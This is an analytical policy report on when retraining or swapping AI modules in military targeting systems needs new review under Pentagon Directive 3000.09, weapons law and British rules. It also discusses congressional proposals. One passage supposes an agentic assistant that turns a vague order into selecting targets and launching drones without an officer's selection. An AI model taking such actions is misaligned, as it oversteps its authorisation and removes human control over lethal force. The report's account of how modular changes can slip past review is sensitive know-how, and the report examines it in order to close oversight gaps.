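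To require new approval, the difference must be substantial, "so as to fall outside the scope of what was previously approved". The directive gives no percentage, test or worked example for "substantially". The comparison is with what was approved earlier, so the wording of that approval can matter more than the size of the change.

Suppose officials have approved a drone that hunts rocket launchers by itself. If they approved it with "recognition module A, version 3", almost any swap falls outside the approval. If they approved it with "any recognition module that finds 90% of launchers in desert or forest", dozens of modules could fit. A programme office that expects frequent swaps has good reason to ask for the second wording, which would mean approving modules that nobody has built yet.

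Engineers could measure the difference between two recognition modules by giving both the same images and counting how often their labels disagree. This count can show changes that an accuracy score does not show. If modules A and B each mislabel 50 of 1,000 images, both are 95% accurate, but if they make their mistakes on different images, they disagree on 100 of them, or 10%. Even a low rate of disagreement can be serious, because a new version might differ on only five images, all of them ambulances that it now labels as troop carriers.

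Small updates can also add up. If $D(V_i, V_j)$ is the share of images on which versions *i* and *j* disagree, then after *n* updates

$$D(V_0, V_n) \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} D(V_{i-1}, V_i)$$

If twelve monthly updates each change 3% of the labels, the latest version could disagree with the approved one on up to 36% of the images, even though no single update would look substantial. The directive guards against this to some extent, because it compares the modified weapon with the one officials approved. The right comparison is therefore between version 12 and the original, which the programme office can make only if it has kept the original in working order.

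Congress may eventually provide a better measure. According to LawAI, the fiscal 2026 defence act requires a standardised framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses. This framework could make two versions easier to compare, though officials would still have to decide how large a difference should require a new review.

### Who makes the judgment

Under the directive, the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies are responsible for submitting weapons to the approving officials for review. In practice, the programme office probably makes the first judgment about a swap, since it has the technical data. It also wants the new module in service on schedule, so it has an interest in finding the change insubstantial.

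The office can ask for advice from the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which the 2023 revision created. The group includes representatives of the Pentagon's policy, purchasing, research, legal, testing and AI offices and of the Joint Staff. Members must be government employees or serving military personnel, so a vendor cannot sit on the group and vote on its own product. But the group advises on whether a weapon needs review only when a department, command or agency requests it, and an office that is confident in its own answer does not have to ask.

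The directive also does not require programmes to document a decision that a modified weapon is still within its earlier approval. By contrast, the under secretary for acquisition must ensure that Pentagon guidance requires them to document any decision that a weapon falls under one of the four exemptions. An investigator could therefore find a written reason why the brigade's semi-autonomous drone was not reviewed, but none for why the launcher-hunting drone was not reviewed again after its recognition module changed.

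Once an exempt weapon is in use, combatant commanders must also ensure that nobody uses or modifies it in a way that takes it outside the exemptions without specific approval. A commander can easily enforce this when a unit wants to remove the officer from the decision, but it is much harder when the change arrives in a routine software update and the commander's staff knows only that the version number has gone up.

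### Three swaps through the flow chart

The directive includes a flow chart to help programmes decide whether a weapon needs the senior review. The first box exempts a weapon that falls within an earlier approval or that the military intends only for semi-autonomous use. The next three boxes cover the remaining exemptions, and a weapon that meets none of the exemptions needs the review.

Whether a swap needs new approval depends heavily on the weapon. The table shows three swaps on the brigade's drone, whose targets an officer selects, and on the approved drone that hunts launchers by itself.

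| Swap | Officer selects the target | Approved drone selects the target |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained version of the same recogniser | No new review | Usually no new review, unless the environment, targets or countermeasures have changed |
| Rival vendor's recogniser with the same target list | No new review | Unclear |
| Pairing module with an automatic mode | Review if the mode selects targets and no exemption applies | Depends on what the earlier approval covered |

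#### A retrained recogniser

Vendor A retrains its recognition module on 40,000 recent images from the war. For the brigade's own drone, the new version needs no senior review under the first box of the flow chart, because the Army still intends only semi-autonomous use. Even if the new version were much worse, the senior officials would have no role, though testers might catch the problem.

The approved autonomous drone is a harder case. Retraining usually changes a module's weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers, but not its structure. The directive does not define "algorithm", so it is unclear whether new weights count as a new algorithm. Its drafters evidently planned for frequent changes, since they required proof before fielding that engineers could reprogram the weapon quickly. A full review of every version would defeat the purpose of that requirement. If the module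 were retrained monthly and three officials had to approve each version in each of two rounds of review, a single slot would need 72 approvals a year. It is more sensible to treat routine retraining as covered by the original approval.

Retraining calls for caution. Wood and Hamilton point out that small changes to the training data can shift a model's behaviour significantly and in ways that are hard to trace. The change that prompted the retraining could also require a review, even if nobody considers the new weights a new algorithm. Vendor A may need new images because the brigade has moved from desert to forest, which is a new environment, or because the enemy has begun using inflatable decoys, which are a new countermeasure.

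#### A rival vendor's recogniser

Vendor B's module fits the same interface and has the same target list. The brigade's own drone again needs no senior review, even though the module that identifies targets for the officer comes from a different company.

Two careful officials could disagree about whether the approved autonomous drone needs approval again. One might argue that the missions, environment, targets and expected countermeasures are all the same. The other could reply that vendor B's algorithm is entirely new. Even the targets may differ in practice. If vendor B's training images for "rocket launcher" included ammunition trucks, the drone could attack vehicles that the original reviewers never considered.

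The second official has the better case unless the earlier approval clearly allowed for other vendors' modules. In an autonomous weapon, the recognition module does much of the judging that an operator would otherwise do, so replacing it changes the part that the reviewers had most reason to examine. But modularity policy is meant to make this kind of swap quick and cheap. Neither the directive nor the modularity law resolves that conflict.

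#### A pairing module with an automatic mode

Vendor C offers a weapon-pairing module with an "automatic mode", which could mean two things. In one version, the officer selects the launcher as the target, and the module then chooses a drone and sends it without checking with the officer again. The weapon remains semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target. In the other version, the module sends a drone to whichever track the ranking module has put first, before any officer has selected that track, so the weapon selects its own target.

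The answer is clearest for the second of the three swaps. The directive requires senior review for weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and for autonomous weapons made by modifying non-autonomous ones. The brigade would need approval before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applied. One exemption would cover the mode if it worked only against rockets already flying towards the brigade's inhabited headquarters and an operator could stop it in time, but it would not cover a strike on the launcher beside the village.

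The case is less clear when a mode is installed but switched off. Suppose the Army buys the second version but orders the brigade to leave automatic mode off. Under the flow chart, the programme office could skip the review by saying that it intends only semi-autonomous use. But the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do, and this one still has the mode. Anyone with access to a settings menu could then switch it on without the review, although a weapon used that way needs approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials. The programme office could avoid both problems by having vendor C remove the mode from the brigade's copy.

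### What is known about past reviews

Little public evidence shows how officials have applied these rules. In September 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson said that the department was always evaluating which reviews its potential systems required, but could not comment on the process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

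Some secrecy is reasonable, since details of an approval could help an enemy work out what a weapon can do, but secrecy also leaves programme offices and outsiders without public precedents. If reviewers have ever decided that a new recognition module was a substantial change, other vendors have no obvious way to learn why.

The defence act for fiscal 2025 called for reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the fiscal 2026 act required those reports to cover legal reviews as well. The 2026 act also requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver under the directive within 30 days of issuing it. Each notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. The requirement also covers waivers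 under any later version of the directive. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* reproduces the notification provision.

These notices make a waiver harder to hide from Congress, but they may arrive after troops have used the weapon. They also cover only waivers, so if a programme office decides that vendor B's module is not substantially different, it needs no waiver and the provision requires no notice. For module swaps, that decision is likely to be much more common than a waiver.

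### The ordered rewrite

NSPM-11 orders an update that accounts for rapidly evolving AI, ensures "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, and follows the memorandum's wider policy, but it does not specify what the Pentagon should do with the word "substantially". The wider policy's call to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment could lead to fewer reviews of modified weapons, while its demand for rigorous testing could justify a stricter rule.

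The White House also ordered the Pentagon to review the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this would be the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Annual revision would let officials correct a bad definition sooner, but programmes would need to know whether an approval given under one year's rules still covered a module swapped in under the next year's.

Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum with six questions, asking for answers by 26 June. Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried update could weaken safeguards and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. Such an incident could also lead an ally to deny the United States access to its bases or airspace, which would give an adversary a reason to cause an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. The questions covered these risks, briefings for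 allies, and the staff available to reduce civilian harm.

The first question, how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision-support systems, is the most relevant to a command post. The 2023 text covers only weapon systems, so a full answer might have to go beyond its scope. None of the six questions is about when a modified weapon needs a new review.

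### Proposals in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act would write the existing review process into law and add requirements for testing, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Systems would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. They would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would ban the use of autonomy and AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

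Liang reports that the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Republican majority accepted the text, which mostly follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The text also draws on a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly, who introduced the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026) on 4 June, the day before NSPM-11.

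Writing the review requirement into law would matter most if the Pentagon wanted to drop the review, because officials can rewrite a directive themselves but would need Congress to change a law. Codification would make less difference to module swaps if the law simply repeated the directive's "substantially differ" test.

Two other parts of the draft could help more. Records of target selection would let testers see whether module B chose differently from module A in the same situation. The draft also includes a central repository for incidents, which Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) also reports. In Liang's account, the repository covers near misses and unintended behaviour too. If incident reports included module versions, officials could learn which kinds of change had caused trouble and set a threshold based on experience.

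Much of the testing would fall to the Pentagon's operational testing office, but Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The House committee's version tells the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves more of the detail to the department. The Senate voted 50 to 46 on 14 July to move towards debating its bill, which was not enough to proceed, and LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records another motion on 27 July. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists only House documents, with no text agreed between the chambers. Without evidence of a final act, the Senate's provisions are best treated as proposals.

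### Is the review too much or too little?

Defenders of the process think people exaggerate the burden. The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flow chart and a working group. These additions could make it look like an obstacle to robotic weapons, but advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that they made the process easier to follow and imposed no major new limits. Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change" in an earlier Breaking Defense report (2023), and another official described it as a clarification, according to DoD ManTech.

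The list of checks supports them. A sensible programme would have a test plan, a legal review, trained operators and understandable controls even if no under secretary asked for them. A vendor who learns at the design stage that officers need a way to cancel a strike can add one much more cheaply than after the drones are built.

Timing is a problem for frequently updated AI, though. Wood and Hamilton warn that testing and evaluating one version can take longer than developing the next. If a review begins only when a module is ready to deploy, a defect found then may force engineers to rework every later version built on it. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review can continue alongside development. They argue that cutting bureaucracy would not solve the problem, because machine-learning systems are inherently hard to test quickly.

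This could help vendor B discover early that its "rocket launcher" label includes ammunition trucks. But the advisers would have no oversight role, and companies would decide when to consult them, so a vendor could still choose not to ask whether its update was substantial.

Critics of the directive can point to its exemptions, its waiver and the secrecy around it. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons has the widest effect on command systems. If an officer approves a proposal every twenty seconds, the brigade's drone still counts as semi-autonomous, so the Army can replace every module that shapes those proposals without a senior review. One argument for this is that three senior officials cannot examine every software update in the armed forces. But the exemption depends on the officer making a real selection, and the flow chart does not include a check on whether the officer can still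 make one.

For weapons that need the review, officials could fix much of the problem without new legislation by writing measurable limits into each approval. The approval for the launcher-hunting drone might allow any recognition module that finds at least 90% of launchers, mistakes no more than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target, and classifies no more than 2% of a fixed set of images differently from the original module. A module that failed any of these limits would go back to the reviewers. The numbers would be open to argument, and the image set would need updating as the war changed. But vendor B would know before delivery whether its module needed a new review, and the programme office would have to record a test result instead of an opinion.

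## Can modules that escape review separately form an autonomous weapon together?

They can. Suppose one module recognises targets, another ranks them, a third pairs them with weapons, and a drone strikes any target whose track number it receives. Together they can select and engage a target without an operator, though none could do so alone. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, so each programme office can correctly report that its own product needs no review, while nobody examines the combination.

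### How the parts add up

The Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets "for engagement". In the brigade's command post, separate products handle selection and engagement. The ranking module can put a track at the top of the list but cannot fire, and the drone fires only when ordered.

That order might be a short message with a track number, a position and a time. Nothing in it shows whether an officer approved the strike or a module generated the message. The Army tested the drone with officers sending the orders, so the drone entered service as a semi-autonomous weapon. The drone itself does not change when a module begins sending the orders instead.

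An engineer could check the combination by drawing the command post as a diagram, with boxes for people and modules and arrows for messages. The combination is semi-autonomous if every route from a sensor to the weapon passes through a person who selects the target. If one route bypasses that person, the combination can select and engage targets by itself. This check requires the complete diagram, which an office that buys only ranking software may never see.

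The Pentagon is trying to make such connections easier. In May 2026, according to CSIS, the Army began Operation Jailbreak, an event at Fort Carson where contractors worked to make their systems exchange data through open interfaces. Each new link could open another route from a sensor to a weapon. If the sensor belongs to the Air Force and the weapon to the Army, the directive does not specify which service should submit the combination for review.

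### Four versions of one command post

The brigade could use the same six modules and the same drone in four ways.

| Version | The officer's part | Status of the combination | What would change the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picks each target | Semi-autonomous | A module that can send strike orders itself |
| 2 | Approves a ranked list | Semi-autonomous if approval fixes the list | A list that keeps updating after approval |
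| 3 | Approves a batch under a time limit | Semi-autonomous if unapproved targets drop out | A timer that releases the strikes when it runs out |
| 4 | Can veto strikes that otherwise go ahead | Autonomous | A rule that nothing happens without approval |

In version 1, the officer looks at forty tracks and picks the rocket launcher. This is how the brigade already works, and the drone remains semi-autonomous.

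In version 2, the ranking module lists twelve tracks and the officer approves the list. The officer has selected those twelve vehicles, so software can decide which to strike first. Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, Operation Spiderweb, divided the work similarly. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, while software on each drone could prioritise targets and continue after losing the radio signal.

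The combination meets the definition of an autonomous weapon if the software can add targets to the list after the officer approves it, even if it never does. For example, if the officer approves the list at 14:00 and the ranking module adds a thirteenth vehicle at 14:03, the drone may strike a target that no operator selected.

Version 3 gives the officer 60 seconds to approve twenty tracks. If a proper check takes 15 seconds per track, the officer can check only four, and approving the whole batch sends drones to sixteen unchecked targets. The combination is still semi-autonomous on the most natural reading, because the directive sets no minimum time or effort for selecting a target, but in practice the software has selected most of the targets.

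Version 3 could be autonomous depending on how its timer works and how the batch is described. If unapproved targets drop out after 60 seconds, an operator has selected every target that remains, but if they are struck anyway, the software has selected them. An operator who approves "these twenty tracks" is approving a list of individual targets. Approving "every rocket launcher in this valley for the next hour" specifies only a type of target within an area, so the software would decide which vehicles qualify.

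Version 4 meets the definition as soon as the officer activates it, because being able to veto a target does not count as selecting it. No exemption would cover a strike on the launcher beside the village, so the brigade would need senior approval.

Yet the officer may have more control in version 4 than in version 3. If the veto window were five minutes per target, the officer would have a hundred times the three seconds available in version 3, enough to study the images and call the drone's pilot. The definition depends on whether a strike needs an operator's selection, not on how carefully the operator makes it. Senior officials would therefore review version 4 but could leave the faster version 3 to the programme office.

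### How a swap or setting crosses the line

In version 3, a single line in a configuration file could determine what happens when the timer expires. If a technician changes that line from "drop" to "release", the brigade has an autonomous weapon, even though it has bought nothing and no module's version number has changed.

A swap can have the same effect, even in the slot that seems furthest from the weapon. Just Security describes "agentic warfare", an idea from the company Scale AI in which AI systems would plan, test and carry out multi-step actions. Suppose the brigade replaces its text assistant with such an agent, which can also operate the other modules. An officer types "deal with the launchers in the valley". The old assistant would have drafted an order for the officer to complete and sign. The new one picks three tracks, uses the pairing module to assign drones, and sends them.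 The officer named a type of target and a place, but software selected the three vehicles, without even the veto in version 4.

Outsiders may struggle to establish afterwards which version a force was using. A 2021 United Nations report discussed the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, in Libya. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously because the report described attacks without a data link to an operator. The drone's maker, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out its precision strikes.

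The directive's testing rules can help catch these changes. After a weapon's initial operational testing, testers must check later software for new "operating states". The Pentagon's director of operational testing can order extra tests for each new state. The director can also require a new test of the whole system after a change to the "state transition matrix", a table showing which states the system can move between.

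For the command post, the four versions could serve as the states. There are twelve possible switches between four states, few enough to test one by one. If the old text assistant could not move the command post out of version 1 but the new one can, the matrix would have a new entry. However, these rules apply only if somebody treats the command post as part of a weapon system.

### Should the software count as the weapon?

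Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS argued in July 2026 that it should. They say the directive already defines autonomy by the operator's role rather than by the technology, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* makes the same point. But they argue that people still apply the definition to the drone or missile, while the decision to strike is moving into the software that commands it.

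One proposal is to keep the directive's test but apply it to any "agent", whether that agent is inside a munition or is software that commands munitions and directs the force.

Their main evidence comes from Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. Ukraine uses about 400 types of drone, and a single strike by a small piloted drone can occupy three to six people. Ukraine's Delta software helps coordinate the drones by combining sensor reports, streaming video with AI analysis, and keeping drones out of each other's way. An army that wants each person to operate more drones has a strong incentive to let such software make more of the decisions. A review that covered only the drones would then miss most of how the system selects targets.

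The nearest American counterpart is the Maven Smart System. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg designated it a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's plans and budget. Bondar and Mande describe it as effectively the backbone of the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. This does not make Maven an autonomous weapon, and they note that it was built for intelligence and targeting rather than for directing thousands of drones in real time. But every combatant command uses it, so a new function that sent orders straight to weapons could affect all of them.

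Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to experiment with autonomy now and to build connecting software that works with any vendor's drones, so that an Army surveillance drone could direct a nearby Navy munition. They also want a single institution to deliver this software. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed a command for robotics and autonomous systems whose duties would include interoperability. If the new command becomes responsible for interoperability, one organisation could at least diagram the complete system.

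One weakness of the proposal is that it describes its scope in two different ways. The formal definition covers an agent that can both select and engage targets, but Bondar and Mande add that the directive would then cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or destruction.

The brigade's ranking module cannot engage a target, so it falls outside the formal definition when an official considers it alone. Unless "agent" can mean several connected modules, such modules could still escape review separately and form an autonomous weapon together. The broader description does cover the ranking module, but it might also cover a program that forecasts the weather for drone flights.

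### Keeping the current definitions

In a July 2026 article in Just Security, Tan argues for clarifying the current definitions rather than replacing them. Among other things, Tan recommends that the Pentagon explain how narrowly an operator must define a "specific target group". A clear answer would settle many cases like version 3, where an officer approves a batch that could be twenty particular vehicles or everything of one type in a valley.

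Tan also recommends explaining how the categories apply to AI agents and to networked weapons, where no single weapon may contain most of the autonomy. This is close to the concern at CSIS, and the two differ mainly on the remedy. Tan's would be easier to adopt. For example, the Pentagon could publish the four versions of the command post with a ruling on each. A programme office could then compare its system with them instead of relying on the vendor's description. Tan warns that contractors will often use whatever terms win contracts, even if this leaves military personnel less clear about what a product does.

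Another reply is that the Pentagon needs no new definition, because "weapon system" can already cover linked parts. The text gives this reading some support:

- The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's general dictionary of military terms, and nothing in the directive limits the term to a munition.
- One exemption covers "networked defense" of a base by an autonomous weapon located somewhere else.
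- Semi-autonomous weapons may include functions that find potential targets and present them to operators, which command software often does.
- Testing must include an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour, which often appears only when parts interact.

This is the better reading of version 4. The modules and the drone together do what the definition describes, and treating them as separate systems would defeat the purpose of the review. But an office that counts only the drone as the system does not clearly break any rule, and no published decision shows that it would be wrong.

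Even under the broad reading, senior officials would not have to review versions 1 to 3, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. But if the ranking module counted as part of the brigade's semi-autonomous weapon, the directive's rules on realistic testing, understandable controls and operator training would apply to the module too. A vendor could no longer avoid those rules by describing its product as office software.

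### The House proposal on decision support

The House Armed Services Committee took a different approach in May 2026. Section 1513 of its *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would order the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies within a year of the act becoming law. The revised policies would have to cover AI-enabled systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about the use of force. The section's examples are systems for planning operations, developing targets, matching weapons to targets, and recommending engagements.

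This would probably cover all six of the brigade's modules in all four versions, because the provision has no exemption for systems whose recommendations a person must approve. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, called it a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

According to Clark, strike planners now ask software what to attack and which weapons to use, then have it build the kill chains. In conventional planning, many specialists can check one another's work, but it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its answer. This is the strongest reason to reject a narrow definition, because reviewers who examine only the drone see only the last step of the plan, after the most important choices have been made.

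One objection is that the wording covers too much. "Materially" applies only to "influence", so an AI tool that supports a decision would count, however small its contribution. An AI translator that helps planners read an intercepted message could qualify. Checks on tools like this also have a military drawback. If every monthly update waits ten days for approval, a brigade spends about a third of the year using software that its vendor has already improved, perhaps to fix a dangerous error.

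William Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in mission planning "begs for legislative oversight". He also warned against unnecessary controls on AI, and expected the hard part to be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the tools improve.

The House text addresses much of this objection by varying the requirements among the systems it covers. The Pentagon would sort systems into categories using factors such as mission context, autonomy, human involvement and the consequences of using them. Each category would have its own requirements for approval and oversight, and testing would have to match the risk. A weather tool might need only an entry in a register, while a ranking module might need trials with officers.

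A tester could sort the brigade's tools by changing one output at a time and checking whether the drone would strike a different target. A wrong label from the recognition module could send the drone to a farm truck, while a wrong weather forecast might delay the flight. Tools that can change the target should go in the stricter category, even if they aren't called weapons.

The section is less reassuring about swaps. It requires "criteria and procedures for rapidly fielding capabilities" after material changes to software, models, data or operational context. Fielding a system means putting it into use, but the committee's summary of the section refers instead to "rapid revalidation", which means quickly checking again that the system works. Other parts of the section require validation and testing, but a Pentagon that wanted speed could put most of its effort into the fielding procedures.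 None of the section's eight required elements mentions combinations of systems, so officials would still have to choose to review the connected command post as well as its parts.

The section before it, Section 1512, is more openly aimed at speed. It would set a goal of deploying new AI systems on the Pentagon's shared AI platforms within 30 days of public release, with a registry to track versions and performance. The brigade could get its text assistant this way, while the policy governing its use in targeting might take a year to write.

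The committee approved the wider bill on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared that version with the Senate committee's draft. No final act appears to be public as of early December, so section 1513 remains a proposal.

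If Congress enacted the section unchanged in December 2026, the Pentagon would have until December 2027 to finish the new policies and would not have to suspend any existing system in the meantime. It would then have to report to Congress at least twice a year until the end of 2032 on which systems and uses it had reviewed and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them. Those reports could give Congress its first regular account of how officials classify software that helps choose targets.

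## How do weapons law and other militaries treat a changed AI module?

The brigade's drone is exempt from the Pentagon's senior review because an officer selects each target, but swapping its AI module can still require a legal review. US policy requires lawyers to review modified weapons as well as new ones, whether or not they are autonomous.

### What the lawyers examine

For most countries, the duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty belongs to states, not to the companies that design weapons, according to *The lawyer belongs at the design table not the final gate*, an article from Pump Court Chambers, a set of British barristers. Vendor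 B can supply evidence about its recognition module, but it cannot carry out the army's review.

The United States never joined the protocol. Wood and Hamilton note that it has reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, and that DoD Directive 5000.01 requires the review today. Another policy, Directive 2311.01, covers all new or modified weapons, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. If any change counts as a modification, every software patch to the drone needs a legal review, so in practice somebody has to decide which patches are significant enough to require one.

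The expert group that discusses lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restated the main legal tests in a draft of December 2025. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), nobody may use such a weapon if any of these is true:

- It is of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering.
- It is inherently indiscriminate.
- It is otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with the laws of war.
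- Its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires in the circumstances.

The last test is the most relevant to AI and the most disputed. At a session in September 2026, the US delegation called this test unclear and said it did not support a new prohibition where existing ones already applied, according to the transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The delegation also pointed out that some rules, such as those on mines and incendiary weapons, depend on the technology. A reviewer has to check these as well.

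Even after a weapon passes legal review, the commander must still distinguish civilians from fighters, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and take precautions in each attack. A lawyer can assess whether an artillery shell is lawful fairly separately from whether a particular attack is, because the shell has no part in choosing the target. A recognition module does, so its reviewer needs to know how often it mistakes a farm truck for a launcher, in what terrain, and whether the officer has the time and the images to notice the mistake.

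Article 36 also covers any "means or method of warfare", not only weapons. A threat-ranking module that changes how a brigade chooses its targets could plausibly count as part of a method, even though it does not fire a weapon. A government that prefers a narrow reading can argue that the method is unchanged because an officer still approves a ranked list, and that only the list is different.

### A review with no finish line

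Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it* says the traditional review assumed that the rifle or missile that passed was the same one that went to war, and a significant modification called for a new review. AI undermines that assumption because an army has good reasons to keep changing its models. Wood and Hamilton point out that models in service benefit from retraining on recent data from the war.

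Suppose a review takes 90 days and vendor A releases a new recognition module every 30 days. On the day the lawyers approve version 1, version 4 is ready. The brigade can use the approved module, which is three versions old, or the current one, which the lawyers haven't reviewed. Most of the 90 days may go on tests that the lawyers need before they can start, in which case hiring more lawyers would shorten any queue for legal review but not the tests.

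An army can also create a legal problem without changing any software. If lawyers approved the module for desert use and the brigade moves to a forest, the approval rests on conditions that no longer apply. A rule that applies only to new software versions would not cover this case.

### How much change should trigger a new review?

The three main rules an army could adopt are to repeat the review when a module's function changes, when its expected effects change, or when a change falls outside the range that lawyers approved in advance. The table applies each rule to the three swaps considered earlier under Directive 3000.09.

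| Rule | Retrained recogniser | Rival vendor's recogniser | Pairing module that can select targets itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in function | No new review | No new review | New review |
| Change in expected effects | Depends on test results | Depends on test results | New review |
| Range approved in advance | No new review within the limits | No new review if the range allows other vendors | New review unless the range included this mode |

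A function rule is the easiest to apply, because an engineer can usually tell from a module's description whether it does a new job. But it fails on the swaps that an open architecture makes most common, in which the new module does the same job as the old one. Suppose module A mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a launcher and module B mistakes one in 100. In a valley with 2,000 civilian vehicles, the officer would see about two false launchers with A and twenty with B. Both modules have the function "label vehicles", so B could replace A without a review.

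A rule based on expected effects would catch module B, but only after someone had measured its errors, and that measurement is a large part of the review the army hoped to avoid. It also takes a lot of data. If a module makes no mistakes on *n* independent, representative images of civilian vehicles, a tester can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below one in 1,000 only when

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.001)} \approx 2{,}995$$

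That is about 3,000 images for one type of error in one kind of terrain. An office short of time could declare that it expects no change in effects, and nobody could contradict it without doing the tests.

Approval in advance moves most of this work to the beginning. As with the measurable limits suggested earlier for the senior review, any version that passed the agreed tests could enter service the same day. But the tests would cover only what the lawyers thought to measure at the time. A version could meet every limit on farm trucks and still start labelling ambulances as launchers. Open architecture makes this harder because the limits on one slot depend on the other slots staying the same. If the approved range permits three recognisers and three ranking modules, the brigade can form nine pairs. With three choices in all six slots, it can form all 729 possible command posts, and the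 lawyers may have seen test results for only one of them.

The December 2025 draft from the UN talks combines the first two rules. Under it, states should review a modification to an autonomous weapon if it has a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. This is better than either rule alone because it would cover both module B, through its effects, and the automatic pairing module, through its function. Someone would still have to set a numerical threshold for "significant".

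A workable compromise would be to approve a range in advance for one vendor's retrained versions and to repeat the review for a new vendor. The lawyers would have a history of how the first vendor's module tends to fail, but none for a module with a different design and training images.

Wood and Hamilton's plan to place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies addresses when a review happens more than what triggers it. They argue that the legal review, the senior review and testing all draw on the same evidence, so advice during development could speed up all three. But the plan suits a closed system better than an open one. An adviser at vendor B learns about module B, but a legal problem may arise only when module B feeds vendor C's ranking module. The integrator is the natural place for at least one adviser, because its engineers see the modules working together.

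### Britain's rules on dependable AI

Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds it. In November 2024, its Ministry of Defence also issued Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which sets rules for AI across the ministry's work, not just in weapons. A British brigade therefore couldn't avoid these rules by describing its ranking module as office software, which is an advantage over a directive that covers only weapon systems.

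In Britain, each major defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for how that organisation applies the ministry's ethical principles for AI. The principles require clear human responsibility for an AI system and a defined means of human control throughout its life. If the brigade switched from vendor A to vendor B, the same senior officer would still answer for the risk.

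After a change, the reliability principle requires the ministry to keep reviewing and testing whether a system performs within acceptable limits, particularly when the system learns over time or moves to a new setting. This includes the move from desert to forest, which a rule about modified software would not cover. The principle doesn't specify how much retesting a new version needs, so the senior officer has to judge. One officer might ask for 3,000 new images, and another might accept the vendor's own results.

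The American and British rules therefore have different weaknesses. Under the American rules, most modules in a command post never reach the officials who conduct the senior review. The British rules cover the whole command post and put a senior person in charge of it, but they depend heavily on that person's diligence and the technical advice they receive, both of which can suffer when a programme has twelve updates a year.

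### SAPIENT: a standard for plugging in sensors

Britain also has a working interface that makes swaps easy: SAPIENT, an open standard for connecting AI sensors to a command system. Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, developed it with industry, and the British Standards Institution publishes the interface document as BSI Flex 335.

In a SAPIENT system, each sensor module does its own detection and classification and sends the result. A fusion module combines the results from several sensors and can send tasks back, such as an instruction to look at a particular area. For the brigade, the sequence would be roughly this:

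1. The infrared camera's module registers with the system and declares what it can detect.
2. It reports its status, so that the rest of the system can tell it is working.
3. It sends a detection with a position, a label and a confidence.
4. The fusion module compares this with the radar's report and asks the camera to look again.

This greatly reduces the amount of data sent. A video stream might need five million bits a second, while a detection message might need a few thousand bits in total.

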